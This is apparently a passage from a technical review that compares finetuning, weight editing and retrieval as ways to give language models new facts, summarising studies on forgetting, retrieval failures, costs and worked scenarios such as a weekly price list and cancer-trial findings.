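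A test with too few questions can miss real damage. If an update destroys 5% of the neighbouring facts, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of the destroyed ones. For a sample of 100, the chance is below 1%. Palit and colleagues began with 1,106 questions that their model could answer and kept the 422 whose answers did not appear in the question, so that the model could not copy them. They also wrote 15 phrasings of each new fact and held back three for testing.

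The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Ask every question several times before training, and record which ones the model always, sometimes or never gets right.
2. Train one copy on the new facts and a control copy on known facts alone, with the same number of updates.
3. Repeat the questions at several points during training and at the end, with the same settings.
4. Count the facts that went from right to wrong, separately for each group.

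Tests for damage should have the model write its answers out in full, because comparing the probabilities of answer options can miss damage. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which were based on those probabilities, fell by only 0.4 points while written answers deteriorated badly. Answers about implied facts also need strict grading.

Reading the wrong answers can also show that new facts are appearing in answers where they don't belong, which an accuracy score alone would not reveal. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the errors that the smallest model in *MixSD* made on MMLU named invented people, places or organisations from the training data.

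If the model recalls neighbouring facts less well after finetuning, the developer can add some of them to the replay data and train again from the original weights. Replayed facts can no longer serve as test questions, so it is best to reserve half of the neighbouring facts for testing at the start.

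## When is retrieval or editing safer than finetuning?

Retrieval is the safest way to preserve what a model already knows, because it doesn't change the model's weights. To answer correctly about a new fact, though, the search has to find the right text and the model has to use it, and in recent tests both steps often failed. Editing tends to be safer than finetuning for a single fact, but finetuning can be safer than making many edits.

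### What retrieval protects

A developer can undo retrieval by deleting the retrieved text from the prompt, which returns the model to its earlier answers. Undoing a change to the weights requires restoring a saved copy of the model, which also undoes every later update.

The text can still disturb answers about the same subject, as it did in the test by Cohen and colleagues, but only when it is in the prompt with the question.

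A simple formula separates the ways in which retrieval can fail:

chance of a right answer = F × U + (1 − F) × M

F is the chance that the search finds the right text, U is the chance that the model answers correctly with that text, and M is the chance that the model answers correctly without it. For a new fact, M is close to the chance of guessing correctly, so retrieval works only if F and U are both high.

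### Half a million updates

Ovadia and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared finetuning and retrieval as ways of teaching a pretrained model the contents of a collection of texts. Later comparisons added model editing, long streams of updates and questions that combine facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these, described in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They built a test set called WikiBigEdit by turning the changes between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 into 506,035 questions with answers. They gave these to five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in eight batches.

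The weight-editing methods did worst. In Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates. LoRA finetuning did better than the editing methods for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined to its starting accuracy or below. Blending the new LoRA weights with the old ones after each batch slowed learning at first, but led to little forgetting later.

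For retrieval, the team stored the questions with their answers and put the two entries most similar to each test question in the prompt. This beat every other method by a wide margin. Accuracy was almost perfect on the stored questions, but this means little because the prompt contained the test question and its answer. Accuracy was 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. These are fairer tests, although a short question with its answer is still easier to match than a passage in a long document.

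Retrieval also showed a kind of forgetting, in that accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell as the store grew. This was presumably because the prompt had room for only two entries, and a larger store held more entries that could be retrieved instead of the right one.

It also barely helped with questions that need two facts. For example, the set includes the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. One question asks which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. It doesn't mention the iPod, so the search has no name to match for the second fact. The search found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both only 10% of the time. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than they could have done with the first fact alone.

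### New findings about cancer treatment

Linked facts in a specialist field are even harder. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on 283 findings published from 2025 onward about cancer treatments, in 48 weekly batches. Each finding records whether one treatment did better, worse or no differently than another for a particular cancer and setting. The five models had 4 or 8 billion parameters. Before any update, they got about 35% of the direct questions right, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

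The table shows the average change over the five models, in percentage points. The advice question describes a patient's disease and setting, then asks for a recommendation without naming the treatments. A language model graded the answers to this question and to those about neighbouring findings, and it could give partial credit.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Advice | Neighbouring findings |
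|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −18.5 | −27.3 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| MEMOIR (edits in a side memory) | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| SEEKR (LoRA with replay) | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| Keyword search | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Right abstract placed in the prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +39.8 | not reported |

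Finetuning was safer than weight editing in this comparison. MEMIT, a weight-editing method, severely damaged knowledge of neighbouring findings. SEEKR, a finetuning method, changed scores on those findings by about a point or less in four of the five models, but in the fifth, a medical version of Llama 3, they fell by 21 points. Some of what SEEKR had taught earlier was also lost. In a separate check, its gain was 51 points on findings just learned and 30 points on earlier ones.

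No method that changed the weights or added a side memory improved the advice. Putting the right abstract in the prompt improved it by 40 points, so the models could use the evidence when they had it, but the search almost never found it for advice questions. A keyword search had the right abstract in its top three results for 40% of direct questions and no advice questions, while a search by meaning had it for 27% and 3%. Without the names of the treatments, little in an advice question distinguishes one trial from the many others on the same disease. Thede and colleagues also let the model write its own search queries and refine them once, which found the right abstract more often but hardly improved the answers.

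Search failures explain the result for direct questions well. If the search succeeds 40% of the time and the right abstract is worth 27.6 points, retrieval should add 11.0 points, and it added 11.2. For reworded questions, where the search succeeded 49% of the time, the same calculation predicts a gain of 9.3 points, but the measured change was −0.6, so something else must have gone wrong. The wrong abstracts retrieved alongside the right one may have misled the models, but direct questions also came with wrong abstracts.

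How the store presents a fact also matters. When the prompt stated the finding outright instead of giving the abstract, the gain on direct questions rose from 27.6 to 59.6 points. Small models apparently have trouble extracting a trial's result from its abstract, though a larger model might not. A search that filters by disease, setting and treatment might also find more of the right trials, but none of the twelve methods used one.

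### Text that contradicts what the model learned

Even when the search works, the model may answer from its weights. *FineTuneBench* (2024) noted that models do not reliably follow retrieved text that conflicts with their pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this with 80 false statements, placed one at a time in a labelled field of Qwen3-8B's prompt. Before any special training, the model acted on the statement in 30% of its answers.

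Those statements were false, so the model should have rejected all of them, and it accepted 30%. But a model often can't tell a false statement from news more recent than its training data, so the tendency to reject errors in the store can also make it reject true corrections. It would probably reject fewer than 70% of real updates, because some of the test statements were absurd and none came with a source or a date.

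The contrast was much larger when a user pushed back. The researchers asked the model about each statement, then objected twice, the second time saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. They ran four such conversations per statement. The untrained model still stood by the statement at the end of 0.6% of them (about two in 320). This rose to 47% after the training described earlier, on documents that each followed a statement of their central fact, and to 55% after further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. In the paper's main comparison, models finetuned on synthetic documents about each fact stood by it more often than either of these trained models.

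If the World Meteorological Organization really had moved to Nairobi, a model given this fact only in its prompt might abandon it if a user cited an old guidebook. A developer can reduce that risk by training the model to rely on its prompt, but the model will then rely on any mistakes there too. That may be acceptable for a price list that one company controls, but it is riskier for web pages, which anyone can write.

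### Reasoning from a prompt and from weights

Supplying facts in the prompt also makes it easier for a model to reason from them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through finetuning or in the prompt. One set described imaginary celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a made-up film. For some of them, the name always came before the description in the training data, and the test asked the model to pick the name that matched a description. After finetuning, accuracy was close to zero, because the model always chose names that had come after descriptions in training. When the whole set was in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect.

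The gap between prompting and finetuning was smaller when the documents covered a richer set of facts. The team wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. Putting the documents in the prompt still gave better results than finetuning on reversed statements and on conclusions that combined two facts. But finetuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other documents supported the same conclusions in a different way. When the training text gave only the larger group that a kind of thing belonged to, neither method was much use for working out other facts about it.

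Facts in a long prompt can interfere with one another, even when the prompt fits in the model's window. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest sets in the prompt. They could do this because the documents repeated many facts. A company whose documents each contain something different could not leave out seven in eight without losing facts. The study used one model from 2024, so newer models may handle longer prompts better.

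### Combining the methods

The best-tested way to combine prompting and finetuning comes from the same study. A model reads the documents in its prompt and writes rewordings, reversed statements and conclusions that follow from several documents together. The developer then adds these to the finetuning data. Finetuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt on the celebrity dataset, and often better on the others. It takes more computation during training but needs no extra text when a user asks a question. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure damage to older facts. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues uses the prompt in a similar way, since the teacher model has the new material in its prompt.

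A developer can also train a model to use supplied facts and keep the facts outside the weights. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trained three open models once to reason step by step from edited facts, then retrieved the relevant facts for each question. They report good results in six editing scenarios. With this method, a developer can add a fact to the retrieval store without training the model again.

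Training a model once to accept facts from its prompt may also do less damage than finetuning it on each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compared how well models could tell real things from invented ones they had never seen, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.94, the model trained to accept facts from its prompt scored 0.84, and models finetuned on a single false fact averaged 0.62.

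### Which conditions favour which method

| Condition | Safer choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few new facts | Text in every prompt; otherwise an edit | Direct comparisons |
| Many separate facts | Retrieval | Direct: WikiBigEdit |
| Facts that change often | Retrieval, with old text deleted | Inference from tests of repeated updates |
| New facts that resemble known ones | Retrieval | Inference from the experiments on key overlap |
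| Questions that combine a few facts | All the facts in one prompt | Direct: Lampinen and colleagues |
| Questions that combine facts from a large collection | Retrieval plus finetuning on written-out conclusions | Inference; each part has support, but not the combination |
| Errors that must be easy to undo | Retrieval | Follows from how it works |
| Very many questions between updates | Editing or finetuning | Direct for cost, not for safety |

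The last row depends on how much time each method takes. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval at most doubled the time per question. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirms that edits to the weights add no time per question but take longer to make than adding text to a store. Methods with a side memory can be the slowest to run. In the MedKIT test, GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer one set of questions, whereas most other methods took 2 to 10. These three are slower because standard software for serving models quickly does not support them, so the gap may close.

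Changing the weights becomes cheaper than retrieval when

questions between updates > cost of one update ÷ extra cost of retrieval per question

If training and testing an update costs a hypothetical $300 and retrieval adds a hypothetical $0.0005 to each question, the two methods cost the same at 600,000 questions. The cost of an update should include the tests for damage described in the previous section, which retrieval mostly doesn't need.

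### One corrected fact

If the WMO's move is the only fact to update, a developer who controls the prompt can add a dated sentence about it to every conversation. This requires no search, so it avoids the most common failure of retrieval.

Ren, Song and colleagues tested single updates on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and used a larger model to grade its free-form answers. Their retrieval method, SCR, stores the new facts as text and selects the relevant ones for each question.

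| Method | New fact | Reworded | Implied facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| GRACE | 31.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 85.0% | 84.0% | 41.9% | 15.5% |

Retrieval ranked first or tied for first on every measure. ROME's damage to unrelated facts is surprising, since Yang and colleagues found little harm from single edits in ordinary models. Reasoning models may be harder to edit. Ren, Song and colleagues describe cases where an edit corrected the next word, but the model then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning.

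A developer who publishes the weights for others to run can't control the prompt, so an edit is usually better than finetuning on the one statement, as the comparison by Meng and colleagues showed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same in models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits carried over to rewordings much better than restricted finetuning did, with about equal damage to unrelated knowledge. Each edit took between 4.5 and 8.7 seconds.

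The direct evidence for this advice comes from small open models, so applying it to the largest commercial ones is an inference. An edit also does little to update the country and the currency, so the developer should edit those facts too, then test them along with the neighbours.

### A weekly price list

For a list of 2,000 prices that changes every Monday, retrieval is the clear choice. Even with O'Neill and colleagues' best method, a model failed most questions about earlier facts after only twenty updates, and a shop may change more than twenty prices in a week. Most of the other prices stay the same, and the model would have to remember them through every round of training. Many products also have similar names, and Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting when names were similar. The model might also accept last week's price if a customer quoted it, as Davidson and colleagues'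 models accepted answers that had been replaced.

The main risk with retrieval is finding the wrong row in the price list or an outdated one. Looking up products by number avoids the first problem, and replacing the whole list each week avoids the second. For an order with five products, the system should look up each price separately, because one search for the whole question could easily miss some. A calculator can then add them up. If someone enters a wrong price, fixing it in the list corrects all later answers.

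None of these studies tested a price list, so the recommendation is an inference. It is fairly safe because the tests of repeated updates agree and an exact lookup is much easier than the searches that failed.

### A specialist field with thousands of linked facts

The evidence is weakest for this case. The closest match is the cancer findings, where the best finetuning method taught the models to answer direct questions but did not improve their advice. Retrieval could have improved the advice if the search had worked. Continual finetuning could therefore produce a model that answers questions about new trials correctly but does not use them when recommending treatment.

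A developer could start by placing the right text in the prompt by hand for a sample of real questions. If the answers become good, the search needs improvement. The developer might then label each document by disease, setting and treatment, store a one-sentence statement of each finding next to the abstract, and search again for any fact that the first result points to. There is direct evidence that stating findings outright helps with direct questions. Labels and repeated searches are reasonable guesses, though repeated search brought little benefit in the MedKIT test.

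If the answers stay poor even when the model is given the right text, it may lack the background knowledge that connects the facts, and finetuning becomes worth its risks. The training data should then include conclusions drawn from several documents, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, and also replay older knowledge from the same field. No one has yet tried this on a collection like the cancer findings. Facts that are likely to change, or that a user needs to check, can stay in the store, where the system can show their source with the answer.
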